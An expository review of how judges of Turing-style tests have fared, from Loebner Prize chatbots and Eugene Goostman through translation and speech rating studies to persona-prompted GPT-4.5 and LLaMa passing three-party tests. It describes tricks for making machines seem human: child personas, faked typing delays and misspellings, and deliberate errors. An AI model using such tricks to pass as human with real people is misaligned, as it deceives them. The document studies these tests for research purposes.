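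Whalen concluded that judges tolerated an irrelevant remark more readily than an admission of ignorance. Weintraub had relied on this from the start with PC Therapist, which usually picked up a word or two from the judge's sentence and replied with a stored joke or saying, often adding part of that sentence. A judge can catch a wrong answer to a factual question, but a joke has no right answer, and a judge who doesn't see how it relates to the conversation may assume that the other person is being witty. Epstein told Discover (1992) that people readily put up with nonsense from "wise men, poets, the mentally ill".

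At some contests judges could watch each letter appear on the screen, and a perfect sentence typed in an instant would have exposed a program. Hutchens therefore simulated typing speed, pauses for thought and spelling mistakes. Slow typing also used up the judge's time, and one entrant typed so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions. *Human-Computer Conversation* reports that the organisers brought in rules on typing speed. In 2017 they switched to sending each message whole, which made simulated typing pointless.

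Hutchens's own winning entry, HeX, combined several of these tricks. He wrote it in February 1996 and gave himself only a month, to show that the contest was badly designed. It tried the following methods in order until one produced a reply:

1. It looked for keywords in the judge's sentence and searched for a matching stored reply that it had not already used.
2. It checked for the usual traps, such as sums and made-up words, and answered them with a joke.
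3. It generated a sentence from a Markov chain, a table of how likely each word is to follow a given pair of words in a collection of text. It used the result only if it passed certain checks, such as containing at least two of the judge's keywords.
4. It put part of the judge's sentence into one of several hundred templates. Asked what a "glooble" was, it could reply that it didn't know what a glooble was.

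Prepared material could also be up to date. The 1997 winner, David Levy's CONVERSE, output strong opinions about a couple whom President Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before the contest. A judge who assumed that programs were finished months earlier would naturally take this as a sign that a person was replying.

A persona could make all these tricks more effective by giving the judge a reason to expect less. The runner-up to CONVERSE claimed to be a fourteen-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. A judge who believes this will forgive gaps in her knowledge that would expose a program posing as an adult office worker. Under the verdict rule, the persona lowers the judge's threshold without changing the quality of the answers.

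### Prepared questions and prepared answers

In 1995 Whalen noticed that judges were trying to catch the machines by saying things nobody would say to a stranger. For the 2007 contest, the organisers screened entrants with simple questions about what a hammer is for, whether a train or a plane is faster, and what someone had said earlier in the conversation. A programmer can easily store an answer about hammers, but the question about the conversation is harder to prepare for because its answer depends on what has already been said.

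A writer who judged the 1997 contest had no wish to trick the programs and grew fond of one of them. She recalls in Salon's *Machine Language* (1997) that another judge asked every partner whether it had learned to drive with a stick shift or an automatic. Loebner had told her that her inexperience might even be an advantage. Richard Wallace, whose program ALICE won in 2000 and 2001, thought the contest unfair because the judges asked aggressive questions, knowing they were hunting for a robot, whereas people online did not.

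The programmers could study the judges' methods because the organisers published the conversations. Before writing HeX, Hutchens obtained the transcripts of all the earlier contests. He found that repeating an answer word for word was the biggest giveaway and made sure HeX never did it. San Martino had relied on this sign in 1991. Hutchens also gave HeX jokes to answer questions about sums and made-up words, which past judges had found useful.

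The programmers also had more time to learn than the judges. Weintraub, Wallace, Wilcox and Worswick each won at least three times, while no judge sat on more than one of the four-person panels of 2007, 2013, 2014 and 2015. New judges could also read old transcripts, but they had only one day to apply what they learned.

A judge could still learn a good deal in that day. Bennie Mols, a science writer who judged a Turing test at the Royal Society in London in 2014, describes one of his conversations in Communications of the ACM. He asked his conversation partner's opinion of the Turing test and got the kind of quip that other chatbots had given him in earlier rounds. He then asked about the situation in Ukraine, because chatbots do badly on politics, and the program promised to get back to him the next day. A long reply then appeared faster than anyone could type and mentioned "my makers".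 By the time he asked for a favourite memory, he had decided that he was talking to a chatbot.

### Eugene Goostman

The best-known program at the Royal Society that day was Eugene Goostman, which played a thirteen-year-old boy from Odessa. Its programmers had started work in Saint Petersburg in 2001 and had entered it in several contests, including the Loebner Prize. The University of Reading organised the 2014 event separately from that year's Loebner contest. Thirty judges each held five paired conversations of five minutes, one with each of five programs. Ten of the thirty failed to identify Eugene as the machine. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

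Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who ran the experiment, published all ten conversations. In the first, the judge asked Eugene what it had eaten for breakfast. Eugene refused to answer the "provocative" question and asked about the judge's job. The judge, an actress and writer, replied, and Eugene offered to read her books if they weren't too tedious. She told it off for its grammar and rudeness, and it told her to calm down. This quarrel took up much of the five minutes. In the second conversation, Eugene answered a question about its weight with a story about a grandfather who had taught it never to volunteer information.

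The persona helped in both cases, because a cheeky boy might well dodge a question and a boy from Odessa might make mistakes in English. The organisers had also warned the judges that some of the hidden humans could be children. The score sheet asked whether each supposed human was a child, a teenager or an adult, and whether they were a native speaker of English. A judge who found a partner strange could therefore put it down to the partner's age or limited English.

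Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, disputed the result in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He said that the 30% was Turing's forecast, not a pass mark, and that five minutes was far too short to establish human-level intelligence. He also thought pretending to be a foreign child bent the rules, and noted that PARRY had fooled a larger share of judges in 1972. But PARRY's judges had only read transcripts, so Eugene faced a harder test in that respect.

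Warwick and Shah replied that Turing had specified five minutes. They read his forecast as a criterion, under which a machine passes if, more than 30% of the time, interrogators fail to make the right identification. They stressed that judges could raise any topic, that each saw a human and a machine together, and that independent adjudicators had supervised the event. In Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges*, Warwick added that Eugene's humour and humanlike errors had evidently deceived the judges, and that this was a useful finding about how people communicate.

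The organisers had a fair case that this test was stricter than most earlier ones, but a weak case that Eugene passed it. Shanahan was right about Turing's forecast, and even if 30% were the pass mark, Eugene cleared it by only one judge out of thirty. With so few judges, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. Judges could also mark a partner as "unsure", and under Warwick and Shah's definition a judge who did this for Eugene had failed to identify it. In 2001, a program had to fool half the judges to win the Loebner Prize's $25,000 award for text conversation, and Eugene would have fallen five judges short.

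### Whether the judges improved

The best program fooled five of ten judges (50%) in 1991 and three of twelve (25%) in 2008, but the drop does not necessarily mean that people had become harder to fool. The 1991 judges had to keep to one topic and avoid tricks, while the 2008 judges could ask anything and compare the program with a human on the same screen. Both changes help the judge. The panels were also so small that chance alone could easily account for the difference.

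Eugene's results, by contrast, give no sign that judges learned to see through a familiar program. It fooled 29% of the judges at an event at Bletchley Park in 2012 and 33% at the Royal Society in 2014. The difference is too small to show that judges had become more gullible, and the later panel was made up of different people.

There is better evidence that individual judges learn during a contest. San Martino and Mols both described how earlier conversations helped them recognise later programs, although neither account gives scores for the first and last conversations. The organisers could have tested this by giving judges the same partners in different orders and comparing how often each partner fooled them early and late in the day.

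The poor results of 1995 suggest that computer journalists who may ask anything are much harder to fool than members of the public who must be polite. This difference in panels and rules could explain the results without any judge having changed. The contest also had no unchanged program that returned every few years as a fixed reference. PC Therapist, which won in 1991, 1992, 1993 and 1995, came closest. But Weintraub told Discover after his first win that he would keep expanding its database, and by 1995 both the rules and the kind of people judging had changed.

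## 2018 to 2022: human ratings of translation, speech and text

The Loebner organisers never had a new panel judge an unchanged program years later. Researchers in translation, speech synthesis and text generation could check their judges more easily, because translated articles and recorded speech can be stored unchanged for years. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups gave the same outputs to different kinds of people, or to new people in a later year, and the verdicts often differed.

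### The claim of parity with human translators

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for a system's translations and their scores for human translations of the same sentences. A careless test makes this standard easier to meet, because noisy ratings hide real differences.

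The team hired bilingual crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and showed them one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time. The workers moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning. Some workers are harsher than others, so the team converted each score x into z = (x − m) / s, where m is the worker's average score and s is the standard deviation of that worker's scores. The team also included deliberately damaged translations and excluded workers who failed to notice them.

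The best machine translation system averaged 69.0 on the slider, about the same as a new professional translation (68.5) and clearly higher than an older human translation that came with the test sentences (62.1).

The team also ran one round three times on the same translations, with almost the same workers. The professional translation averaged 68.6, 68.6 and 68.5, while Microsoft's three systems each lost 1.5 to 2.1 points from the first run to the third. The workers may have gradually learned to spot the machines' mistakes, but each run had only about 600 ratings per system, so the drop could also be chance. Hassan and colleagues declined to compare raw scores between campaigns, partly because the set of systems in a test affects how good each one seems.

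### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that raters had missed the difference because they saw each sentence on its own. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience and asked them to choose between Microsoft's translation and the human one, with ties allowed. Four translators saw the Chinese text and compared the translations for accuracy, and four others saw only the English and compared its quality. Both groups judged some single sentences in random order and some whole articles.

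| What the translators compared | What they saw | Choices for the human translation, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Quality of English | Single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) |
| Quality of English | Whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) |

All but the first result differ significantly from an even split. On the question Microsoft had asked, professionals who saw single sentences did no better than the crowd workers at finding a gap between human and machine translation, but they found one when they could read the whole article. One article was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine gave it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice the inconsistency. The extra context lowered raters'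 opinion of the machine translation, though their standards need not have risen.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem, this time in the test sentences. Half were originally English news sentences that translators had put into Chinese for an earlier contest. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it should be easier for a machine to translate. For each sentence, the researchers had five people rank translations by a human, Microsoft's system and Google Translate. The human translation clearly beat Microsoft's on sentences originally written in Chinese. On those originally written in English, Microsoft's was slightly ahead, though not significantly.

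They also found the same split in the ratings from Microsoft's own crowd workers. The human translation led by about five points out of 100 on the Chinese originals and had no lead on the rest. The crowd workers had evidently noticed some of the difference, but mixing the two groups of sentences had hidden it.

The five judges in the new test were two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology. Toral and colleagues turned each group's rankings into ratings, on which a larger gap means a more consistent preference. The professionals' rankings gave the human translation a rating of 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20. The researchers' rankings gave them 1.32 and 0.94, which was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13 (kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). With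 so few judges, though, the differences between the groups may reflect individual habits as much as training.

### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

A much larger comparison came from Google. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used translations from the 2020 round of WMT, a yearly translation contest, and included several by humans. They had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. These are some of the average scores for translations from English into German:

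| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation that paraphrased freely | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd workers rated everything as good and saw little difference between the best and the worst. The professionals gave the best human translation nearly the same score as the crowd workers did, but scored the weakest machine a point and a half lower than the crowd workers did. Toral and colleagues cite an earlier project in which crowd workers were also more lenient than professionals towards machine translation, in all eleven languages it covered. If a company had used crowd workers one year and professionals the next, an unchanged system's scores would have fallen steeply, purely because of composition change.

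The two groups also ranked the translations differently. The crowd workers placed the free paraphrase below the best machine translation, while the professionals placed it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easy to check against the original.

In the most detailed part of the study, professionals marked every error they found, up to five per segment (usually a sentence). A major error counted 5 points, most minor ones counted 1, and a segment too garbled to analyse counted 25, so a low score was good. For Chinese into English, the contest's crowd workers had ranked one of the human translations last of nine. The professionals ranked it ahead of all the machines, and they put the crowd's second-ranked system ninth out of ten. Expertise explains only part of the difference, because the crowd workers had compared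 each translation with an English reference translation and had not seen the Chinese.

The professionals also differed from one another. Of the six who marked the Chinese–English translations, the harshest found an average of 6.27 points of error per segment and the most lenient found 3.50. That gap is larger than the one between the averages for machine translations (5.3) and human translations (3.5). It had little effect on the ranking, because each professional marked all ten translations of the same articles. But replacing one professional with another could have moved every score by more than the difference the study was meant to measure.

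These studies compare different people, or the same people with more to read, within a short period, so they are not evidence that judges change over time, apart from a faint hint in Microsoft's repeated round. They also concern systems from 2017 and 2020, so they don't show how the translation systems of 2026 compare with professional translators.

### Old voices in new company

Speech researchers did repeat their tests after several years. They usually measure quality with the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5, which can hide disagreement among listeners. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) describe one system that received almost as many 5s as 1s.

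Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, returned to the 2013 Blizzard Challenge, a contest in which teams build synthetic voices from the same speech recordings. They picked the best voice from each older technology and had new listeners rate how natural these voices sounded in a test that also included four modern systems. The older voices scored a full point lower than they had in 2013. According to Cooper and Yamagishi, the three older voices kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant.

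Range-equalising bias, the tendency of listeners to stretch the scale to fit what they hear, could produce both effects. If the best synthetic voice in a test is mediocre by later standards, listeners may well still give it a 4 because nothing else in the test deserves one. When much better voices are added, they get the 4s and 5s, and the old voice drops to a 3. The weaker old voices then have less room below it, so differences between them become harder to detect.

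The recordings were the same, so the lost point shows that listeners judged them differently, but this may not be judge drift. Nine years had passed, the listeners were different people and the test contained better voices. By 2022 people were also used to hearing computers speak. Adaptation-level theory, which holds that people judge things against the level they are used to, would predict lower scores even without the new voices. To separate the effect of this adaptation from that of the better voices, researchers would have to play today's listeners the complete 2013 test with nothing added.

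Later work by the same researchers suggests that a voice's mean opinion score depends heavily on the other voices in the test. The Irish research centre ADAPT reports in *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* that, in four experiments based on the 2013 contest, the presence of both better and worse systems affected the scores.

The listening tests with smaller and smaller groups of good systems, in which one system lost 1.28 points, also help here. The full 1.28 is not a clean measure of the bias, because the listeners in the original test of 187 systems were native speakers of Japanese and those in the later tests were native speakers of English. It is safer to compare the later tests with each other. The system, which was the best entry from the 2011 Blizzard Challenge, scored 4.12 in the original test. English speakers gave it about 3.2 when they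 heard it among 23 good systems, and others gave it about 2.8 when they heard it among only the top 11. This last drop of 0.4 is the part of the fall best explained by the change in the other systems, since both groups of listeners were recruited in the same way and heard the same collection of recordings.

The stretching helps distinguish systems of similar quality. The original test found only two statistically significant differences among all pairs of the top eleven systems, while the narrowest test found 25. A researcher who wants to know which of several good voices is best should test them without bad ones, but should not expect the scores to mean anything outside that test.

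Rankings have been more stable than scores. Cooper and Yamagishi had listeners rate the 187 systems together, most of them from contests held between 2008 and 2020, and compared the new results with the original ones contest by contest. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The scores had typically moved by between a quarter and three quarters of a point. This could be partly because the listeners were now Japanese and partly because each system was heard alongside different ones. The Blizzard organisers had tried to keep some continuity by including the same speech program, Festival, every year, but they built its voice from each year's new recordings, so the voice changed from year to year.

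Readers often cannot tell how much the choice of listeners affected a published speech score. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee examined 80 papers from a 2022 speech conference and found that many left out important details of how the researchers recruited, paid and instructed their listeners.

Speech researchers continue to look for a better test. In 2022 listeners still found the modern systems less natural than a human voice. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 synthetic speech was often indistinguishable from human speech, and argues that current evaluation methods are increasingly inadequate. For now, ADAPT recommends MUSHRA, in which listeners rate several systems together with a high-quality reference recording and a deliberately poor one. Even MUSHRA does not fully remove the bias. Cooper and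 Yamagishi cite an experiment in which the scores changed with the mix of good and bad samples, although the deliberately poor recordings stayed the same.

*MUSHRA–1S* (2025) therefore proposes testing one system at a time against a fixed reference and a fixed poor recording. A draft test plan hosted by the internet standards body IETF (2026) describes the same method for speech codecs, which compress speech for transmission. With no other systems in the test, a better new system cannot lower an old one's score. But a listener who has grown used to better voices at home could still rate the old system lower.

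### Text that raters could not tell from human writing

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked whether ordinary raters could still recognise machine-written text. They recruited 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each of them five stories, local news articles or recipes. Some passages were written by people, and the rest came from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 or its successor, GPT-3. The raters rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and explained their rating or suggested how to make the passage more humanlike.

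Raters who saw GPT-2's text correctly identified the author as human or machine 57.9% of the time. Those who saw GPT-3's text were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. They did not seem to realize how poorly they were doing, since about half of their answers were still "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the comments on GPT-3 and human passages by the kind of reason given. Nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter concerned meaning. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. Many raters were looking for the faults of older programs, and one wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer". Raters also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, and others took them as a sign of a machine. GPT-3 had written a story about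 a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and one rater took this as proof of a human author, reasoning that a machine would not understand such a wish.

The researchers then tried three short forms of training on 1,170 new raters, who judged the same passages. One group read advice to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. A second group practised on three passages and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. The third practised on three pairs of passages, each with one written by a person and one by a machine.

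| Training | Correct answers | GPT-3 passages recognised as machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% |
| Written advice | 52% | 39% |
| Three single examples | 55% | 50% |
| Three pairs | 53% | 50% |

Only the single examples improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Accuracy rose most for stories, from 48% to 57%, perhaps because the examples corrected a belief that machines cannot be creative.

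The right-hand column changed much more. Untrained raters took 64% of GPT-3's passages for human writing, and raters who had seen three examples took about 50%. In a Turing test, the model's pass rate would have dropped by 14 points on the same passages, although accuracy rose by only five. Trained raters called about 55% of all passages human, down from about 65% among untrained raters. They were also more confident, answering "definitely" about 65% of the time. Half of their reasons concerned content, twice the share among untrained raters. The examples changed what raters looked for and made them more likely to answer "machine", but barely improved their ability to tell the two apart.

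This experiment is not evidence of drift either, because the trained and untrained raters were different people. It does show that a few minutes' experience can change a pass rate. People who use chatbots every day see far more than three examples, but nobody tells them which of the things they read online came from a machine.

Clark and colleagues advised researchers who had to use quick online tasks to train raters with examples, but said it was better to ask whether a text was useful than whether it seemed human. Two years later, Chatbot Arena similarly asked visitors which answer was better. Researchers still ask whether a text seems human. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues did so in 2026, but their judges saw a human answer and a machine answer side by side, while Clark's raters judged each passage alone.

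## 2023 to 2026: Turing tests of large language models

The raters in Clark's experiment read finished passages and could not question the writer. By 2023 language models could hold a conversation on almost any topic, and researchers went back to live tests. The biggest was an online game called "Human or Not?", which more than 1.5 million people played in its first month, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot, so the bots passed about 40% of the time.

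Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen thought the game's rules made this figure hard to interpret. Players had twenty seconds for each message and had to show that they were human while judging whether their partner was. The game also included no obviously bad program, so nobody could check whether players were paying attention. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen built a public website where judges had up to five minutes, only had to judge, and sometimes talked to ELIZA, a keyword-based program from the 1960s.

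Those judges took GPT-4 for a human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on its prompt. They took real people for human 66% of the time. Because the site relied on unpaid volunteers, some human confederates amused themselves by pretending to be machines, and when few people were online a judge might meet one machine after another. Jones and Bergen excluded 2,104 games for that reason.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a test with 500 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played only one game. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. They judged real people to be human in 67%.

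Judges in both tests mistook about one in three real people for machines. Jones and Bergen attribute this to changing assumptions about AI. When machines talk badly, judges can assume that anyone who talks well is a person, but judges who expect more of machines will mistake more people for them. If so, the human pass rate could be used to measure judge drift. It has shown no clear trend so far: it was 73% in "Human or Not?", 66% and 67% in the next two tests, and 71% among the San Diego undergraduates tested by Rathi, Bergen and Jones in *Judging the Judges* (2025). However, the judges and rules differed each time, so a real fall of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

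### A person and a machine side by side

In all these tests, the judge talked with one partner and decided whether it was a human or a machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, returned to Turing's arrangement, in which the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. They posted the first results in March 2025 and published the full paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played eight five-minute games, four as the judge and four as the person being questioned, and 1,023 games remained after exclusions.

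| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen had set the standard for passing in advance. Judges had to do no better than chance at telling the model from a human, but better than chance at telling ELIZA from a human, since otherwise they might be guessing. With a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B passed with both the undergraduates and the Prolific workers. Without the prompt, both models clearly failed with the undergraduates. Their scores with the Prolific workers were not significantly below 50%, but those samples were small.

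Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, which is awkward for a test of indistinguishability. They could evidently detect a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and reversing every verdict would have made them right nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen raise this objection themselves. They answer that one of two real people might also seem more human than the other, so a machine only has to be more convincing than most people.

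Every system did worse with the undergraduates than with the Prolific workers, by 6 to 21 points. Students were judging fellow students and could ask about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang. They also asked more questions about logic and maths, but they did better than the Prolific workers with nearly every line of questioning, so no single type of question explains the gap. LLaMa's pass rate was nearly 20 points higher with the Prolific workers. The difference in judges is not the only possible reason, because the confederates were different people too.

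Jones and Bergen later tested whether five minutes was too short by having 205 Prolific participants chat for fifteen. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 passed 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the five-minute test, but still could not pick out either language model.

### What a persona prompt changes

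Even the bare prompt in these experiments told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions that human players saw. The persona prompt added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Adding this persona doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate, which was not significantly higher than ELIZA's with the bare prompt.

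The most successful prompt from the 2023 website described someone young and cheeky who had heard about the game on TikTok, typed mostly in lower case, spelled badly, was poor at maths and did not know very much. Jones and Bergen also delayed each reply by one second plus 0.3 seconds per character, with a random amount on top, so a forty-character message took at least thirteen seconds to arrive.

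Programmers from the Loebner contests would have recognised most of this. Hutchens had faked typing speed and spelling mistakes, and CONVERSE had talked about the previous night's news. Whalen's night cleaner and Eugene Goostman's thirteen-year-old were personas with an excuse for ignorance. Those personas hid gaps in the programs' knowledge, but judges are more likely to spot GPT-4.5 because its answers are too knowledgeable and too well written. In the three-party games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who picked a partner as the human for not knowing something any AI should know. Turing anticipated this in 1950, when he suggested that a machine should get its sums wrong on purpose.

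It is fair to ask whether a machine that needs such a prompt has really passed. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, and that bad spelling alone cannot make a machine seem more human than the real person the judge is also talking to. This is a good answer to anyone who equates GPT-4.5 with PC Therapist, because PC Therapist needed a topic that excused nonsense, while GPT-4.5 had to answer whatever the judge asked. But nobody had coached the human confederates, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done equally well if told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. Brian Christian's careful performance at the 2009 Loebner contest suggests that people, too, can learn to seem more human.

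Persona prompts fool human judges but leave evidence in the text that software can detect. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, ran detection software on transcripts of 557 of the same three-party games. The original judges had been right 68.5% of the time against machines without a persona and 39.9% against machines with one. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in the wording, picked out the right conversation 89% of the time, and persona prompts made little difference to its accuracy. It did badly only on ELIZA, where it was right 59% of the time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than machines in general.

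### Tests that the machines did not pass

Judges did much better in two earlier three-party experiments cited by Jones and Bergen, one by Restrepo Echavarría and one by Temtsin, Proudfoot, Kaber and Bartneck (2025), where they identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Both experiments used older language models, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because the prompt and the form of the test can also change a model's result substantially. GPT-4o passed 21% of the time with a bare prompt when judges compared it with a human, and 77% of the time with a persona when judges talked to one partner at a time.

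Machines also seem to find it harder to pass as human in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and human evaluators were right 73% of the time. Judges can use a voice's tone and timing as well as its words, and a prompt that asks for slang and missing commas doesn't change the tone or timing.

Di Maio and colleagues put people and language models into four-member group chats for three minutes, then asked every participant, including the models, to identify the humans. Nobody knew how many humans were in the chat, so judges could not identify them by elimination. Participants sometimes mistook models for people, but with 17 people and 19 models, the experiment was too small to give a dependable pass rate.

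### ELIZA as a fixed reference

ELIZA is the closest thing to a fixed reference in these experiments, because Jones and Bergen used the same modern version of its DOCTOR script in their 2023, 2024 and three-party tests.

| Test | Judges | Design | Games with ELIZA | ELIZA's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023 | Website visitors, who could play repeatedly | One partner, up to 5 minutes | 171 | 22% |
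| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | Prolific workers, one game each | One partner, 5 minutes | About 100 | 22% |
| Rathi and colleagues, 2025 | Undergraduates | Reading transcripts of one-partner games | Not stated | 12% |
| Jones and Bergen, first reported 2025 | Undergraduates | Human and machine side by side, 5 minutes | 60 | 18% |
| The same experiment | Prolific workers | Human and machine side by side, 5 minutes | 73 | 27% |
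| Its replication, 2026 | Prolific workers | Human and machine side by side, 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |

Among live judges, the rate has stayed between 17% and 27%. At face value, people's ability to recognise the sixty-year-old program has changed little.

Judges' reasons for mistaking ELIZA for a person had changed since the 1960s, when Weizenbaum's users felt that it understood them. Some judges on the 2023 website thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI model. It lacked the wordy helpfulness they associated with language models, and it made few factual mistakes because it stated hardly any facts. In the three-party games, one judge chose ELIZA because it was sarcastic, and another wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". These judges had an idea of how a chatbot sounds, presumably from ChatGPT and its rivals, and ELIZA did not fit it.

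A steady pass rate can therefore hide judge drift. If judges who expect little of machines are replaced by judges who expect machines to be polite and articulate, ELIZA may lose credulous votes from the first group but gain mistaken votes from the second, and its pass rate could stay at 22%.

The designs also differ too much for small changes in the table to be meaningful. The website's judges had one partner each, so they could answer "machine" every time, and they leaned that way, which lowered every partner's pass rate. When judges have two partners, they must call one of them human, so ELIZA gains whenever the person beside it is dull or evasive. A steady score for ELIZA does not mean that two panels would judge other programs alike. GPT-3.5 passed 14% of 28 games on the website with the most successful persona prompt, and 50% of its games on Prolific with a slightly modified version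 of that prompt. The two tests may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but no one could have predicted such a large change from ELIZA's 22%.

The two Prolific experiments with paired partners are the most comparable. The rate at which judges took ELIZA for human fell from 27% in the first to 17% in the second. For LLaMa, whose published weights do not change, the rate fell from 65% to 56% with the same persona. Either drop alone could be chance. Together they suggest that the later judges did somewhat better, but those judges also had three times as long. Running the five-minute version again would show whether people had become harder to fool.

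### Whether judges learn

Judges have not reliably improved during an experiment. In the live part of Rathi and colleagues' study, 111 undergraduates played 616 games with one partner at a time. The partner was human in 221 games and an AI in the rest, either ELIZA or GPT-4o with one of nine prompts. The judges correctly identified the partner as human or AI 64% of the time. Another fifty people from the same student population each read fifty of the transcripts and were right 60% of the time, which was not significantly worse.

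The readers judged GPT-4o with the TikTok persona to be human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for real people. They recognised ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they were not calling everything human. Their accuracy did not rise as they worked through their fifty transcripts. Those who said they knew a lot about language models, or had more experience with them, were no more accurate than the rest.

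When Rathi and colleagues drew live judges and readers from the same population, the gap between them was four points. An earlier version of this experiment, which drew the two groups from different populations, had found a gap of 16 points. Much of the apparent advantage of live questioning in that version may have been due to differences between the people in the two groups.

On the 2023 website, by contrast, judges became more accurate as they played more games, and those who knew something about language models did better than those who knew nothing. Some of the apparent improvement with play may be selection, because people who are good at a game are more likely to keep playing it. In the 2024 experiment and the three-party tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use had a consistent effect on accuracy.

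Yet some people are very good at spotting machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust ...*, hired freelancers to read magazine and newspaper articles of under a thousand words, half of them by language models. Four freelancers who didn't use language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five others, who often used language models for writing and editing, flagged 93% of the machine-written articles and only 3% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles, which included text from several models.

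Nobody told the five which answers were right, so feedback during the study cannot explain why they did so much better than Rathi's readers. But they may have had similar feedback earlier, through their work. A person who edits ChatGPT's drafts for a living sees thousands of sentences and knows where each came from. A judge in a Turing test may repeat the same mistake many times without finding out. Clark and colleagues trained raters on just three passages with the answers attached, and those raters improved by five points. Jones and Bergen suggest trying practice with feedback in live tests too.

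How people use chatbots probably affects their ability to detect AI more than how often they use them. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day counts as a frequent user in a survey, but Russell and colleagues would have classed that person as a non-expert. This could be why the Turing test surveys found so little effect from frequent use.

The task was also easier because an article has hundreds of words in which a reader can notice a stock phrase or a formulaic ending. On the 2023 website, the average conversation was 323 words, counting both sides, and GPT-4's persona included an instruction never to use a full sentence where a word or two would do. Disguising the writing does not seem to be enough to fool the experts. Russell and colleagues also tested articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written under instructions meant to make them seem more human, and four of the five experts still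 caught between 87% and 100% of them. Nobody has yet reported how such experts would do in a five-minute chat.

Russell and colleagues found the first of the five experts through a pilot, in which that person scored almost perfectly, and then looked for four more with similar backgrounds. The results show that very good detectors exist, but five people chosen this way cannot show how common such detectors are among people who write with AI.

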